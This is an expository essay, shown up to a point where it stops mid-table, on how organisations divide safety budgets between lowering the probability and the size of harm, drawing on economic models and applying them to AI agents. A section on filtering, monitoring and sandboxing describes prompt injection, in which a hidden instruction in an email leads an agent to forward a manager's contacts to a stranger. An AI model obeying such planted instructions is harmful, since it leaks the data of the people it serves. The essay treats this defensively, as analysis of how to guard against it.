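# Dividing safety spending between making harm less likely and making it smaller

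## Two ways to reduce expected harm

Organisations that run risky systems can spend money to reduce expected harm in two ways. They can make harm less likely, as when a chemical plant trains its operators so that fewer of them open the wrong valve. They can also make harm smaller, as when the plant builds a wall around a tank so that a spill stays in the yard. Economists have analysed this choice since Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker published a theory of it in 1972. Companies that develop or deploy AI models now face the same choice, and it is not obvious that they divide their money well. Judging how they divide it requires knowing which safeguards make harm less likely and which make it smaller, and people classify several common AI safeguards differently.

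### Expected harm and its two factors

Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. If a company faces a 10% chance this year of an accident that would cost $100m, its expected harm is $10m. This figure is an average, since the company will lose either nothing or $100m. It is useful because the company can compare it with the price of a safeguard.

Safety spending can go to prevention, which lowers the probability of harm, or to damage limitation, which lowers the size of harm once it occurs. *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) illustrates the difference with floods. Flood barriers, better drainage and sealed doors make water less likely to get into a building. Raising the electrical equipment off the floor and building with waterproof materials reduce the loss if water does get in.

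In the $100m example, halving the probability to 5% reduces expected harm from $10m to $5m, and so does halving the size of the loss to $50m. Doing both reduces it to $2.5m, so the second halving saves only $2.5m. If each halving costs $3m, either one alone brings a net gain of $2m, but a company that buys both spends its second $3m to save $2.5m. A cut in probability saves that cut multiplied by the size of the loss, so a company that has already made the loss smaller gains less from making it less likely. A low budget for damage limitation may therefore be a sign of neglect, or it may mean that the company has prevented so much harm that little remains to limit.

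Many systems fail more than once, and for these the frequency of incidents replaces the probability of a single one. Ceci and Cretarola (2025), in *Self-protection and self-insurance for general risk models via a BSDE approach*, model losses that arrive at random over time. In their model, prevention scales down the rate at which losses arrive, and damage limitation scales down the size of each loss. A company that averages twelve incidents a year at $1m each has an expected annual loss of $12m, which it can lower by reducing either the number of incidents or the cost of each.

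Economists call prevention "self-protection" and damage limitation "self-insurance", but in business self-insurance usually means keeping cash to pay for losses instead of buying insurance. The two senses are mixed up even in technical work. Ceci and Cretarola list higher deductibles and contingency reserves as examples of self-insurance, and a page later they add fire-resistant construction. Fire-resistant walls mean that less of the building burns. A $100m reserve ensures that the company can pay for a $100m loss but does not make the loss smaller, as self-insurance is supposed to do in Ceci and Cretarola's own model. Reserves are therefore not damage limitation. Neither is market insurance, a contract under which an insurer pays for a loss, because it moves the cost to the insurer and does not by itself save any of the building.

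### Filtering, monitoring and sandboxing

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by opening files, sending email, running commands or filling in web forms. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers on how attackers exploit agents and how developers defend them. One of the main attacks is prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a web page or document, and an agent that reads it carries it out as if it came from the user. Filtering, monitoring and sandboxing help protect against both prompt injection and the agent's own mistakes.

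Filtering means screening training data, inputs or outputs and blocking whatever the filter classes as harmful. Suppose an AI agent reads a manager's inbox and drafts replies. An input filter checks each incoming message and removes a hidden instruction to forward the manager's contacts to a stranger. An output filter checks each reply before it is sent and blocks one that contains a bank account number. Some filters apply fixed rules, such as a list of permitted web addresses, while others use a second model to classify the text. Both kinds act before the harm occurs, so filtering is mainly prevention. It can also limit the size of the harm. For example, a rule that blocks any payment above $500 lets small frauds through but caps the loss from each one.

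Monitoring means watching what a system does to detect harmful actions and stop or undo them. A retailer might have a coding agent work on its website overnight while another program reads the log of the agent's commands and halts the agent if it starts to copy the customer database. Kim and colleagues point out that a monitor that follows a whole run can detect a series of steps that each look harmless but together amount to an attack.

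Whether monitoring lowers the probability or the size of harm depends on when the alarm comes. If the monitor halts the agent before the first customer record leaves, it prevents the harm. If the alarm comes when half the records have gone, the monitor saves the other half. If it comes the next morning, the retailer can only reset passwords and warn its customers, which may still reduce what the thieves can do with the data. In the $100m example, a monitor that catches half of all incidents before any loss cuts the probability of harm from 10% to 5% and the expected loss by $5m. A monitor with the same detection rate that catches incidents midway, after $50m has been lost, leaves the probability at 10% but lowers the average loss to $75m, which cuts the expected loss by $2.5m.

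Several coding agents ask for the user's approval before they write a file or run a command. Because the agent waits for the user's answer, asking makes harm less likely, provided the user reads the request. Kim and colleagues warn that frequent requests wear users down.

Sandboxing means running a system inside limits on its access to files, networks and accounts. A company might give its coding agent a copy of one project in a closed environment with no internet connection. The sandbox prevents the agent from emailing out the customer list. The agent can still wreck the project, but the sandbox limits the damage to that copy, whereas an unrestricted agent might have wrecked every project on the company's servers. Kim and colleagues also describe designs with a separate agent for each application, each confined to its own tools. In such a design, an attacker is as likely as before to hijack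 the calendar agent but can't use it to reach the bank account.

Kim and colleagues group defences by how they fit into the system: protection while the agent runs, secure architecture, identity and access control, and hardening of individual components. This grouping suits engineers, but it doesn't separate defences that make harm less likely from those that make it smaller. A company that kept its accounts under these four headings therefore could not tell how much it spends on prevention.

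### Why authors sort the same measures differently

Harm usually comes at the end of a chain of events, and whether a measure prevents harm or limits it depends on which event one calls the harm. This difficulty predates AI agents. Ceci and Cretarola put smoke detectors under prevention, although a smoke detector sounds only when something is already burning. Their choice makes sense if the harm is a fire that damages the house, but not if it is any fire at all. With the office assistant, a malicious email arrives, the agent obeys it and sends a message, and a stranger uses the contacts. An output filter that stops the message prevents the harm if the harm is the leak, but only limits it if the harm is the hijacking of the agent.

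Authors who write about the same kind of risk therefore disagree about how to classify some measures. Chong, writing about cyber risk in general, counts access controls and computer monitoring as prevention, and backups, disaster recovery and incident response (a team's work to investigate an intrusion, remove the intruder and restore service) as damage limitation. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, a model of how far firms deploy AI when breaches are costly, groups incident response with monitoring, threat detection and the enforcement of access controls as spending that lowers the probability of a breach. For Choi, the architecture the firm has inherited determines the size of the loss: how it has divided up its data, who holds which privileges, and how well its design contains an intruder.

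Choi separates what a firm spends in the current period from what it has already built, while Chong separates what happens before a loss from what happens after it. Each distinction is reasonable for its purpose, and one can defend Choi's placement of incident response, since a response team might eject an intruder before any data leaves. But the two distinctions divide the same budget very differently, as in the example of a hypothetical firm with $10m to spend.

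| Spending | Amount | Side on Chong's sorting | Side on Choi's sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $4m | Prevention | Prevention |
| Enforcing access controls | $2m | Prevention | Prevention |
| Incident response | $4m | Damage limitation | Prevention |
| Share spent on prevention | | 60% | 100% |

A critic using Choi's sorting could accuse this firm of spending nothing on damage limitation, while one using Chong's would find the same spending fairly evenly divided.

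Some models apply all security spending to one factor, either the likelihood of a loss or its size. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, combine infrastructure, software and human expertise into a single level of security. A higher level makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not change the loss from one that does. In *A Bonus-Malus Framework for Cyber Risk Insurance and Optimal Cybersecurity Provisioning* (2021), each security measure instead takes up to a fixed amount off every loss. This can also reduce the number of losses. If a measure takes up to $1m off each loss, a $5m loss becomes $4m and an $800,000 loss disappears. A model that assigns all security spending to one factor cannot show how a firm should divide its budget between the two.

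Other authors doubt that the distinction is worth making. Lee (1998), in *Risk Aversion and Self-Insurance-cum-Protection*, observed that many actions people take against a loss serve both purposes, and analysed them as a single activity. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) makes the same point about safety measures, and uses "self-protection" for anything that reduces the probability or the size of a loss, not only for prevention. Chong objects that models with one combined activity tie the two effects together mechanically. If an organisation can buy backups without buying firewalls, a model should include that choice.

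Both sides have a point, but no accounting rule will reconcile them, because the benefit of a measure that reduces both the probability and the size of harm can be divided in more than one way. Suppose a sandbox cuts both the probability and the size of the $100m accident by 30%. Expected harm falls from $10m to $4.9m, a saving of $5.1m. Calculating the effect on probability first attributes $3m of the saving to prevention and $2.1m to damage limitation. Calculating the effect on size first reverses the two figures. The cost of the sandbox is no easier to divide, since the company paid one price for it. Chong notes a similar problem with separate measures, because a single upgrade to a firm's security can provide the basis for both prevention and recovery.

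A claim that a company spends too little on damage limitation means little until its author has said which event counts as the harm and whether each measure counts as prevention or damage limitation. Once these definitions are the same for every company, one can compare budgets. Measures that make harm both less likely and smaller are best put in a separate category.

### An organisation's own loss and the harm to others

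Whether a safeguard is worth buying also depends on who bears the $100m. If the retailer's coding agent leaks the customer database, the retailer might lose $20m in legal claims, repairs and lost sales, while its customers lose $80m to fraud. The $80m is an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose decision causes it. A safeguard that halves both losses saves $5m in expectation, but only $1m of that goes to the retailer. If the safeguard costs $3m, a retailer that counts only its own losses won't buy it, even though it would save the retailer and its customers more than $3m in total.

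A measure can also reduce one of these amounts without changing the other. Backups let the retailer reopen its website quickly but don't help customers whose data has already been taken. Contract terms that bar customers from suing reduce the retailer's loss by making customers bear more of the harm. Limited liability has a similar effect because the party that caused a harm can be made to pay only up to a limit set by law or by its own assets, and any harm above that limit costs it nothing more. Conversely, a retailer that pays for fraud checks on its customers' accounts reduces their losses but increases its own costs.

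Theoretical work does not always distinguish the two. In Choi's model, the term for the size of the firm's loss depends on both how well the firm contains a breach and how much liability regulators impose on it. Better containment reduces the amount of data an intruder gets and lighter liability does not, but both reduce the loss in the firm's own calculation. Choi does treat harm to outsiders separately, as an additional loss that counts for society but not for the firm. Records of breach costs often omit this harm. If they come from companies' own accounts, they will include the retailer's $20m but miss most of the $80m, and a budget that looks generous compared with the first figure can be far too small for the two combined.

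## Models of an organisation that bears its own losses

The simplest economic models assume that an organisation pays for all the harm it causes. It therefore saves a dollar for every dollar of harm it avoids, so economists can calculate how much it should spend on prevention and on damage limitation. Limited liability and harm to other people complicate the calculation, but the models that include them start from this case.

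### The last dollar on each side

Suppose a company spends x on prevention and y on damage limitation. The probability of harm, p(x), falls as x rises, and the size of the harm, L(y), falls as y rises. The company wants to minimise its expected harm plus its spending:

p(x)L(y) + x + y

An extra dollar of prevention lowers the probability a little, and the company saves that reduction multiplied by the size of the harm. If the saving is more than a dollar, the company should spend more, and if it is less, the company has already spent too much. The same reasoning applies to damage limitation, where an extra dollar saves the reduction in size multiplied by the probability. At the best split, the last dollar on each side therefore saves exactly one dollar of expected harm. If p′ and L′ are the rates at which probability and size change with spending (both are negative), the rule is:

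−p′(x)L(y) = 1 and −p(x)L′(y) = 1

In the earlier example, an accident has a 10% probability and would cost $100m. If p(x) = 0.1/(1 + x) and L(y) = 100/(1 + y), with all amounts in millions of dollars, the first $1m spent on prevention halves the probability and the second reduces it to a third of its original value. Spending on damage limitation reduces the size of the loss in the same proportions. Since the two are equally effective, the company should spend the same amount on each, and the rule reduces to 10/(1 + x)³ = 1, which gives about $1.15m on each.

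| Plan | Prevention | Damage limitation | Remaining expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | $0 | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| Best plan with prevention alone | $2.16m | $0 | $3.16m | $5.32m |
| Best split | $1.15m | $1.15m | $2.15m | $4.46m |

Under the prevention-only plan, the last dollar spent on prevention saves one dollar, while the first dollar spent on damage limitation would save $3.16. The company gains by moving money from prevention to damage limitation until the last dollar spent on each saves the same amount.

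The even split depends on prevention and damage limitation being equally effective. If a dollar of damage limitation does half as much, so that L(y) = 100/(1 + y/2), the company should spend $1.71m on prevention and $0.71m on damage limitation. If it does a quarter as much, the first dollar of damage limitation saves only 79 cents once the company has spent the right amount on prevention, so the company should spend nothing on damage limitation. Prevention's share of the best budget is therefore 50% in the first case, 71% in the second and 100% in the third. An outsider who knows only that a company spends its whole safety budget on prevention can't tell whether that is a mistake.

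If a contract obliges the company in the original example to spend $4m on damage limitation, an accident will cost it only $20m, and its optimal spending on prevention falls from $1.15m to $0.41m.

A company can also divide its budget well and still spend too little. If its board allows only $1m in total, the best split is $0.5m on each side, and the last dollar on each side then saves about $2.96. The split is right because these savings are equal, but the company should spend more in total, since an extra dollar on either side would save more than a dollar. Detecting this underspending requires knowing how much the last dollar saved, which accounts that list spending by category don't show.

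### Market insurance and risk aversion

Under the basic rule, a certain loss of $10m is as bad as a 10% chance of losing $100m. Most people would prefer the certain loss, and so would many companies if losing $100m might bankrupt them. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker's 1972 theory allowed for both this preference and market insurance. Ceci and Cretarola summarise its two main conclusions as being that market insurance is a substitute for damage limitation but can be a complement to prevention.

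Market insurance can replace damage limitation because a company pays for both in advance and both leave it with more money after an accident. Suppose an insurer charges 12 cents for each dollar it would pay out. A fire wall that costs $1m and reduces the loss by $10m costs 10 cents per dollar of protection, so the company should build it. A sprinkler system that costs $1.5m and reduces the loss by another $10m costs 15 cents per dollar, so insurance is the better buy. If the insurer raises its price to 20 cents, the company should install the sprinklers as well. A company may therefore spend little on damage limitation simply because insurance is cheap.

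The effect of insurance on prevention depends partly on how the insurer sets the premium. If the insurer covers the whole $100m loss and charges the same premium whatever the company does, the company gains nothing from making the accident less likely. If the insurer can check what the company does and charges the expected loss, halving the probability from 10% to 5% cuts the premium from $10m to $5m, so the company has a reason to pay for prevention.

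Insurance priced in this way can even lead a cautious company to buy more prevention than it would without insurance. This is possible because, as Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985, people who dislike risk more will spend more on damage limitation but may spend either more or less on prevention. For example, suppose someone with wealth of 100 faces a 20% chance of losing 50, and can pay 2 either to lower the probability to 16% or to cut the loss by 10.

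| Choice | Wealth without the accident | Wealth after the accident | Probability of the accident | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | 100 | 50 | 20% | 90 |
| Prevention | 98 | 48 | 16% | 90 |
| Damage limitation | 98 | 58 | 20% | 90 |

All three choices give the same average, so someone who cares only about the average is indifferent between them. Anyone who dislikes risk prefers damage limitation to no spending, because it takes 2 from the good case and adds 8 to the bad one. Prevention makes the bad case rarer but worse, since the person has paid for it and still suffers the full loss. Whether a risk-averse person wants it depends on how much they dislike risk. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would pay for prevention here, but someone whose utility is −1/w⁶, where w is wealth, would refuse because they suffer far more from low wealth. A person who looked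 only at the worst outcome would turn down any prevention that did not remove the risk altogether.

If this last person can insure the full loss at its true expected cost, the premium is 10, which leaves wealth of 90 whether or not the accident happens. Prevention that lowers the probability to 15% costs 2 and reduces the premium by 2.5, so wealth rises to 90.5 in both cases. The person therefore buys the prevention they refused when uninsured. Insurance and prevention can be complements in the sense that if insurance became so expensive that the person dropped it, they would stop buying prevention too.

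The result is not general. Ceci and Cretarola cite later work on companies that judge risk with distortion risk measures, which give extra weight to the worst outcomes. In that work, companies never reduce prevention when insurance becomes more expensive. Both findings assume a particular attitude to risk, and few outsiders know a company's attitude. A low prevention budget could come from a reckless company, or from one so cautious that it puts its money into surviving an accident.

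### Thresholds that reward only one kind of spending

Some companies judge a risk by how much they could lose in a bad year, and the measure they choose can completely change how they divide their safety spending. Chong compares two common measures. Value-at-Risk at a 95% confidence level is the smallest amount that has at least a 95% chance of covering the loss. Tail Value-at-Risk at the same level is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. In Chong's model, a company either loses a known amount or loses nothing, and it minimises the sum of its spending and whichever measure it has adopted.

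Applied to the $100m accident at the 95% level, the two measures give quite different figures:

| Probability | Size | Expected harm | Value-at-Risk | Tail Value-at-Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100m | $10m | $100m | $100m |
| 10% | $50m | $5m | $50m | $50m |
| 5% | $100m | $5m | $0 | $100m |
| 5% | $50m | $2.5m | $0 | $50m |
| 5% | $1,000m | $50m | $0 | $1,000m |
| 2.5% | $100m | $2.5m | $0 | $50m |

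Once the probability is down to 5%, the company avoids the accident 95% of the time and its Value-at-Risk is zero. It is zero whether the accident would cost $50m or $1bn, so the company has no reason to pay to make the accident smaller.

Chong proves that under Value-at-Risk the best plan is always to spend nothing, to spend only on prevention, or to spend only on limiting damage. If the company reduces the probability of a loss to the threshold, the size of the loss no longer affects Value-at-Risk, so spending on limiting damage is wasted. Reducing the probability further is also wasteful, so the company stops exactly at the threshold. If the probability stays above the threshold, Value-at-Risk equals the full size of the loss however likely the loss is, so spending on prevention is wasted. The result holds even when doing both together is cheaper than doing them separately.

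In Chong's numerical example, an accident initially has a 30% probability and would cause a loss of 1. The company can reduce the probability to as little as 5% and the loss to as little as 0.2. At a 70% confidence level it does nothing, because a 30% probability already meets the standard. At 85% it cuts the probability to 15% and leaves the loss at 1. At 95% it would have to cut the probability to 5%, which costs more than it is worth. It instead reduces the loss to 0.93 and leaves the probability at 30%, so an accident is twice as likely under this stricter standard as at 85%.

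Tail Value-at-Risk still depends on the size of the harm when an accident is rare. If the probability of an accident is below the share of cases in the tail, the measure equals expected harm divided by that share, so at the 95% level it is twenty times expected harm. Reducing either probability or size lowers it, and a mixture can be best. In Chong's example, a company that uses this measure at the 70% level cuts the probability from 30% to 24% and the size from 1 to 0.98. At higher levels a mixture is no longer best. At 99% the tail is the worst 1% of cases, and since the company can't get the probability below 5%, every case in the tail is an accident. Prevention then doesn't change the measure, so the company again spends only on reducing size.

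How large the reductions are also depends on whether the two kinds of spending compete for the same few engineers or share costs. Chong's company at the 70% level cuts the size of the harm by less than 2% when the two compete, and by about 6% when they share costs strongly.

With a more complicated cost function, Chong finds two equally good plans. One leaves an 18% probability of a loss of size 0.98, and the other a 28% probability of a loss of size 0.83. A plan halfway between them also satisfies the rule that the last dollar spent on each side should save a dollar, but it is slightly worse than either. Two companies with the same risks and costs could therefore both be right to divide their budgets differently, and a company that checked only this rule could settle on a plan that was not the best.

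Chong's numbers are illustrations, and real losses come in more than one size, but the problem with thresholds does not depend on the numbers. If an AI developer's only safety target is to keep the probability of a serious accident below 1% a year, making the accident smaller does not count towards the target. Making the accident either less likely or smaller would count towards a target for expected harm. Both would also count towards a target for the average loss in the worst cases, at least while the accident's probability is below the share of outcomes that the target covers.

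### Gordon and Loeb's ceiling on prevention

The best-known model of security spending considers prevention alone. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published it in 2002 in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, and Callegaro and colleagues restate it before extending it. An attack occurs with probability p and succeeds with probability v, and a successful attack costs ℓ. If a company spends a further z on security, the probability that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z, v). The company chooses z to maximise its net benefit:

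(v − S(z, v))pℓ − z

If there is a 50% chance of an attack, a 20% chance that it succeeds and a loss of $100m if it does, the expected loss before any new spending is $10m. The best amount of new spending, z, is again the amount at which the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two families of functions S, the best spending never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. For a $10m expected loss, the ceiling is $3.68m. For example, if each extra dollar removes the same fraction c of the remaining probability that an attack succeeds, spending z reduces the expected loss from D to De^(−cz), and the best spending is ln(cD)/c. As a share of the original expected loss, this is ln(cD)/(cD), which reaches its maximum of 1/e when cD equals e. The company spends less than this maximum if security spending is less effective, because it isn't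 worth much, or if it is more effective, because less of it is needed.

The ceiling is often well above the best amount to spend. In the earlier example with prevention alone, which fits one of Gordon and Loeb's families, the company should spend $2.16m, about 22% of its expected loss.

The model requires three things of S: a system that attackers can't breach stays that way, a company that spends nothing new keeps its old vulnerability, and each extra dollar reduces the probability of a breach by less than the one before. These conditions alone do not produce the 37% ceiling. Suppose a company with an expected loss of $10m has many similar machines to secure, and each dollar it spends removes only very slightly less risk than the one before, until $9m has removed nearly all of it. Each dollar saves about $1.11, so the company should spend close to $9m, or 90% of its expected loss. The ceiling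 holds for the two families because their returns diminish quickly from the start.

Even where the ceiling holds, it is easy to misapply. The variable z is spending on top of the protection a company already has, so the company's whole security budget can't be meaningfully compared with 37% of its remaining expected loss. The size of the loss is fixed in the model, so the ceiling gives no guidance on damage limitation, except that a company that halves the size of its losses also halves the ceiling on its prevention spending. The loss also includes only what the company itself bears.

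The 2002 model also has only one period. Callegaro and colleagues extend it to attacks that arrive in clusters, with each attack making more attacks likely for a while. In one of their simulations, the background rate is 27 attacks per unit of time, but the long-run average is 67.5 because attacks trigger others. Security also becomes less effective as technology changes, so the company has to keep paying to maintain it. They find that a company that raises its spending when attacks begin does much better than one that fixes its spending in advance. A budget that looks too small in a quiet year could therefore be sensible, provided the company can increase it quickly.

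### Containment and the use of AI

Gordon and Loeb take the firm's exposure to attack as given. Choi extends their approach to a firm that also decides how widely to use AI, and that thereby changes both the probability and the size of its losses. The firm chooses its deployment of AI, α, and its security spending, d, to maximise this profit:

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

The first term is the value of using AI, which grows with the AI's capability, θ, and with how well the firm has organised its work to use it, μ. The second is the cost of reorganising the firm around AI, which rises faster and faster as deployment widens. The third is the expected loss from breaches. The fraction α/(α + d) is the probability of a breach, which rises with deployment because each new agent gives attackers another way in, and falls with security spending. The loss from a breach, λαθ, rises with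 deployment, capability and λ, which is high when the firm is bad at containing an intruder. The last term is security spending.

For a given level of deployment, the firm should raise d until the last dollar saves a dollar of expected loss. This happens when λα²θ/(α + d)² = 1, and solving for d gives:

d* = α(√(λθ) − 1)

If λθ is 4, the square root is 2 and the firm should spend one unit on security for each unit of deployment. If better containment halves λ, then λθ is 2 and the firm should spend 0.41 units for each unit of deployment. If λθ is 1 or less, breaches cost so little that the firm should spend nothing on security for its AI systems.

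The ratio falls by more than half, but total security spending may hardly change, since a firm with better containment also uses more AI. When λθ is above 1, the best deployment is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ). Setting both θ and μ to 2 gives these results:

| | λ = 2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 1.00 | 2.17 |
| Security spending per unit of deployment | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Total security spending | 1.00 | 0.90 |
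| Probability of a breach | 50% | 71% |
| Expected loss from breaches | 2.00 | 3.07 |
| Profit | 0.50 | 2.36 |

The firm with better containment has more breaches and higher expected losses, but it is also far more profitable. It has used its safety improvement to take on more risk, much as a driver with better brakes might drive faster. The 71% probability of a breach covers only the exposure that AI adds, not the firm's total exposure. Anyone ranking the two firms by their losses would conclude that the better-protected one was managing its risks badly. Interpreting loss records correctly requires knowing how much each firm was using AI.

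The table does not include the price of better containment. Choi treats λ as fixed because it depends on inherited architecture that takes years to change. The difference in profit, 1.86, is the most that the firm would pay to halve λ. Choi adds that if each further improvement costs more than the last, a sensible firm will leave some of the weakness in place, and calls this "rational security debt".

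Choi's main result is that better AI can lead a firm to use less of it. Under the formula for the best deployment, a small increase in capability θ raises the value of each unit of AI at a rate of 1 and the cost of breaches and security at a rate of √(λ/θ). If λ is greater than θ, the cost rises faster than the value, so the firm deploys less AI. With λ and μ both at 2, the best deployment falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, then rises to 1.68 at a capability of 5. If λ is 1 or less, deployment never falls as capability rises.

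This happens only if more capable AI comes with wider access. A hospital might let a simple model summarise appointment notes but give a more capable one access to every patient's record, because the better model is useful mainly when it can reach them. If the hospital's controls can't limit what the model does with that access, an attacker who hijacks it can do more damage. To represent this, Choi makes damage proportional to capability. If firms can limit the better model to the access the old one had, better AI never reduces deployment.

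It is unclear how often firms are in this position. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed. This shows that excessive access is common, but Choi notes that no dataset records whether it grows with capability. To illustrate the model, Choi sets λ for four industries using IBM's figures for the average cost of a data breach. The values include 0.71 for retail, 1.25 for financial services and 2.00 for healthcare. With these values, a retailer offered an upgrade from a capability of 0.5 to 2 accepts it, while a bank and a hospital refuse. The bank's decision is close, with a value of 1.76 for the old system and 1.69 for the new one. Choi presents the values of λ as a ranking of industries rather than as measurements, so the bank's refusal should not count as a prediction.

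### An attacker who responds

Attackers in Choi's model make no decisions, but real attackers choose their targets and may give up on one that is too well defended. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models an attacker who sees how well a company protects its AI system and then decides how hard to look for a weakness.

They first consider how far a company can get by continuing to test and repair. Suppose that there are 1,000 possible attacks, that each round of testing has at least a 1% chance of finding any given unrepaired attack, and that repairs work and last. After 991 rounds, the company has at least a 95% chance of having repaired everything. It finishes much faster if one repair covers a whole family of similar attacks. If each round tests one of the 1,000 attacks at random, repairing them one by one takes about 7,500 rounds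 on average, but only about 225 if the attacks fall into 50 equal families and each repair covers a family.

However, new tools and longer conversations keep adding possible attacks. Majumdar and Chavan show that a company can then eventually repair each attack and still have some unrepaired attack at every moment. The assumption that repairs last is also a strong one for AI, because further training can undo earlier safety work. Prevention of this kind may never be complete, so limiting the damage still has a role.

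In the second part of the paper, the company buys discovery and incident response before the attacker moves. Discovery uses automated tests and people who try to break the system, and it finds weaknesses at a rate m. Incident response repairs the system after a break-in at a rate q, so a break-in lasts 1/q on average. The company and the attacker race to find the same weakness. If the attacker makes an effort a, and one unit of effort finds weaknesses at a rate of one, the attacker wins the race with probability a/(a + m).

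The attacker gains v for each unit of time that the break-in lasts and pays c for each unit of effort, so the expected profit is:

(v/q) × a/(a + m) − ca

The attacker does best by choosing the effort a at which a + m = √(vm/(cq)). The probability of a break-in is then 1 − √(mqc/v), or zero if this is negative. If m = q = c = 1 and v = 4, the attacker makes an effort of 1 and has a 50% chance of breaking in.

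The probability of a break-in depends on discovery and repair only through their product, mq. Once the product reaches v/c, the attacker can't make a profit and doesn't try. Fast repair therefore helps to prevent break-ins, even though it starts only after one has happened, because it leaves the attacker less time to benefit. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's scenarios, extra spending on repair alone lowers the probability of a break-in from 50% to 36%. It also lowers the average time that the system spends compromised from 0.50 to 0.22, counting cases with no break-in as zero. Classifying incident response as damage limitation would leave out its effect on the probability of a break-in.

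The effect on probability disappears when a company pays for both discovery and repair and the attacker still finds it worthwhile to attack. If repair becomes cheaper, the company buys more of it and cuts discovery by just enough to keep the product of the two the same, so break-ins become shorter but no rarer. In one of the paper's examples, attacks are cheap (c = 0.25), discovery is priced at 0.6 and repair at 1.2. The table compares a company that can buy both at these prices, a company whose repair rate is stuck at 1, and a company that can buy both once the price of repair drops to 1.0. The last case can be worked out from the paper's formulas.

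| Company | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Probability of a break-in | Average time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed repair rate | 2.78 | 1.00 | 58% | 0.58 |
| Buys both | 1.21 | 2.30 | 58% | 0.25 |
| Buys both, with cheaper repair | 1.10 | 2.52 | 58% | 0.23 |

A count of break-ins would show no difference between the three companies, although the first spends more than twice as long compromised as the other two.

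Whether the company should pay enough to deter the attacker altogether depends on c, the attacker's cost of an attack. When c is 0.6, deterrence is the best plan, and it costs 2.58 if the company can buy both discovery and repair, or 3.40 if it can buy only discovery. When attacks are cheaper, deterrence costs more than the harm it would avoid, and the company should accept some break-ins. At the lowest value of c that Majumdar and Chavan try, 0.125, the company should put all its extra money into repair. A company facing cheaper attacks may therefore do better to shift its budget towards limiting damage than to try to keep every attacker out.

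Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration and did not fit them to real attacks. Their conclusions about repair depend on the harm growing steadily for as long as the break-in lasts. That assumption is reasonable for an intruder who runs up the company's computing bill, but a thief who copies the customer database in the first minute has done most of the harm before any response team arrives. If the harm comes from an AI agent's own mistake, there is no attacker to discourage, so faster repair can reduce the size of the harm but not how often the agent makes the mistake.

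## Models in which the harm falls on others

A company that pays for all the harm it causes has good reason to divide its safety spending well. Many companies pay for only part of the harm they cause, because the law caps their liability or their assets would run out before they compensated everyone. Companies also share networks, suppliers and AI models, so one company's precautions can protect others or divert attackers to them. Economists have modelled each of these situations, and their models differ on whether companies will neglect prevention or damage limitation.

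### Four kinds of precaution

Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. The usual view is that such a party takes too little care, since part of the loss falls on someone else. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, showed that the effect on care depends on what the precaution does. A pilot's care makes a crash less likely but hardly changes how bad a crash is. A neighbour who makes less noise at night reduces the size of the nuisance. A driver who slows down makes an accident both less likely and less severe. A shipowner can separately buy navigation equipment, which makes a shipwreck less likely, and lifeboats, which save people after one.

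The difference arises because a party that can't pay in full pays the same amount however large the harm is. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) gives the example of a party with assets of 100 and a 10% chance of an accident that does harm of 120. If the party does less to limit the damage and the harm grows to 240, the expected harm rises from 12 to 24, but the party still expects to pay 10, so it bears none of the increase. If it instead does less to prevent accidents and the probability rises to 20%, the expected harm again rises by 12, but the party's expected payment rises from 10 to 20, so it bears most of the increase.

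The running example of a $100m accident with a 10% probability shows how much this matters. As before, spending $x million on reducing either the probability or the size of the harm divides it by 1 + x, so the first $1m halves it. In the table, the company is assumed to be legally liable for all the harm up to a cap of $50m.

| What the spending reduces | Best spending | Spending with a $50m cap | Lowest cap that leads to the best spending |
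|---|---|---|---|
| Probability only | $2.16m | $1.24m | $100m |
| Size only | $2.16m | $0 | $53.2m |
| Both, through one measure | $1.71m | $1.71m | $41.4m |
| Each, through a separate measure | $1.15m on each | $1.24m on prevention, $0 on damage limitation | $74.6m |

When spending reduces only the size of the harm, the company chooses between spending the right amount and spending nothing. Spending the right amount, $2.16m, would cut the harm to $31.6m and bring the company's total expected cost to $5.32m. Spending nothing leaves a 10% chance of paying the $50m cap, for an expected cost of $5m. The company therefore spends nothing, even though it could have paid the $31.6m. If the cap were $60m, spending nothing would have an expected cost of $6m, so the company would spend the $2.16m.

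A single measure that reduces both the probability and the size of the harm works best, because a company that buys it to lower the probability also reduces the size. The company still spends too little if the cap is low enough. With a $40m cap, it spends $1m instead of $1.71m.

### How a liability cap shifts spending to prevention

The case with two separate measures is the one in which a company divides a budget. If nothing limits its liability, the best plan is the one worked out earlier, with $1.15m on each side and a total cost of $4.46m. A company with a liability cap can also give up on damage limitation and treat every accident as costing it the cap. If the cap is t and it spends s on prevention, it then pays:

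0.1t/(1 + s) + s

This is lowest when s = √(0.1t) − 1. The company compares the result with $4.46m and chooses the cheaper plan.

| Cap | Prevention | Damage limitation | Probability of an accident | Size of the harm | Cost to the company | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | $0.41m | $0 | 7.1% | $100m | $1.83m | $7.49m |
| $50m | $1.24m | $0 | 4.5% | $100m | $3.47m | $5.71m |
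| $80m | $1.15m | $1.15m | 4.6% | $46.4m | $4.46m | $4.46m |

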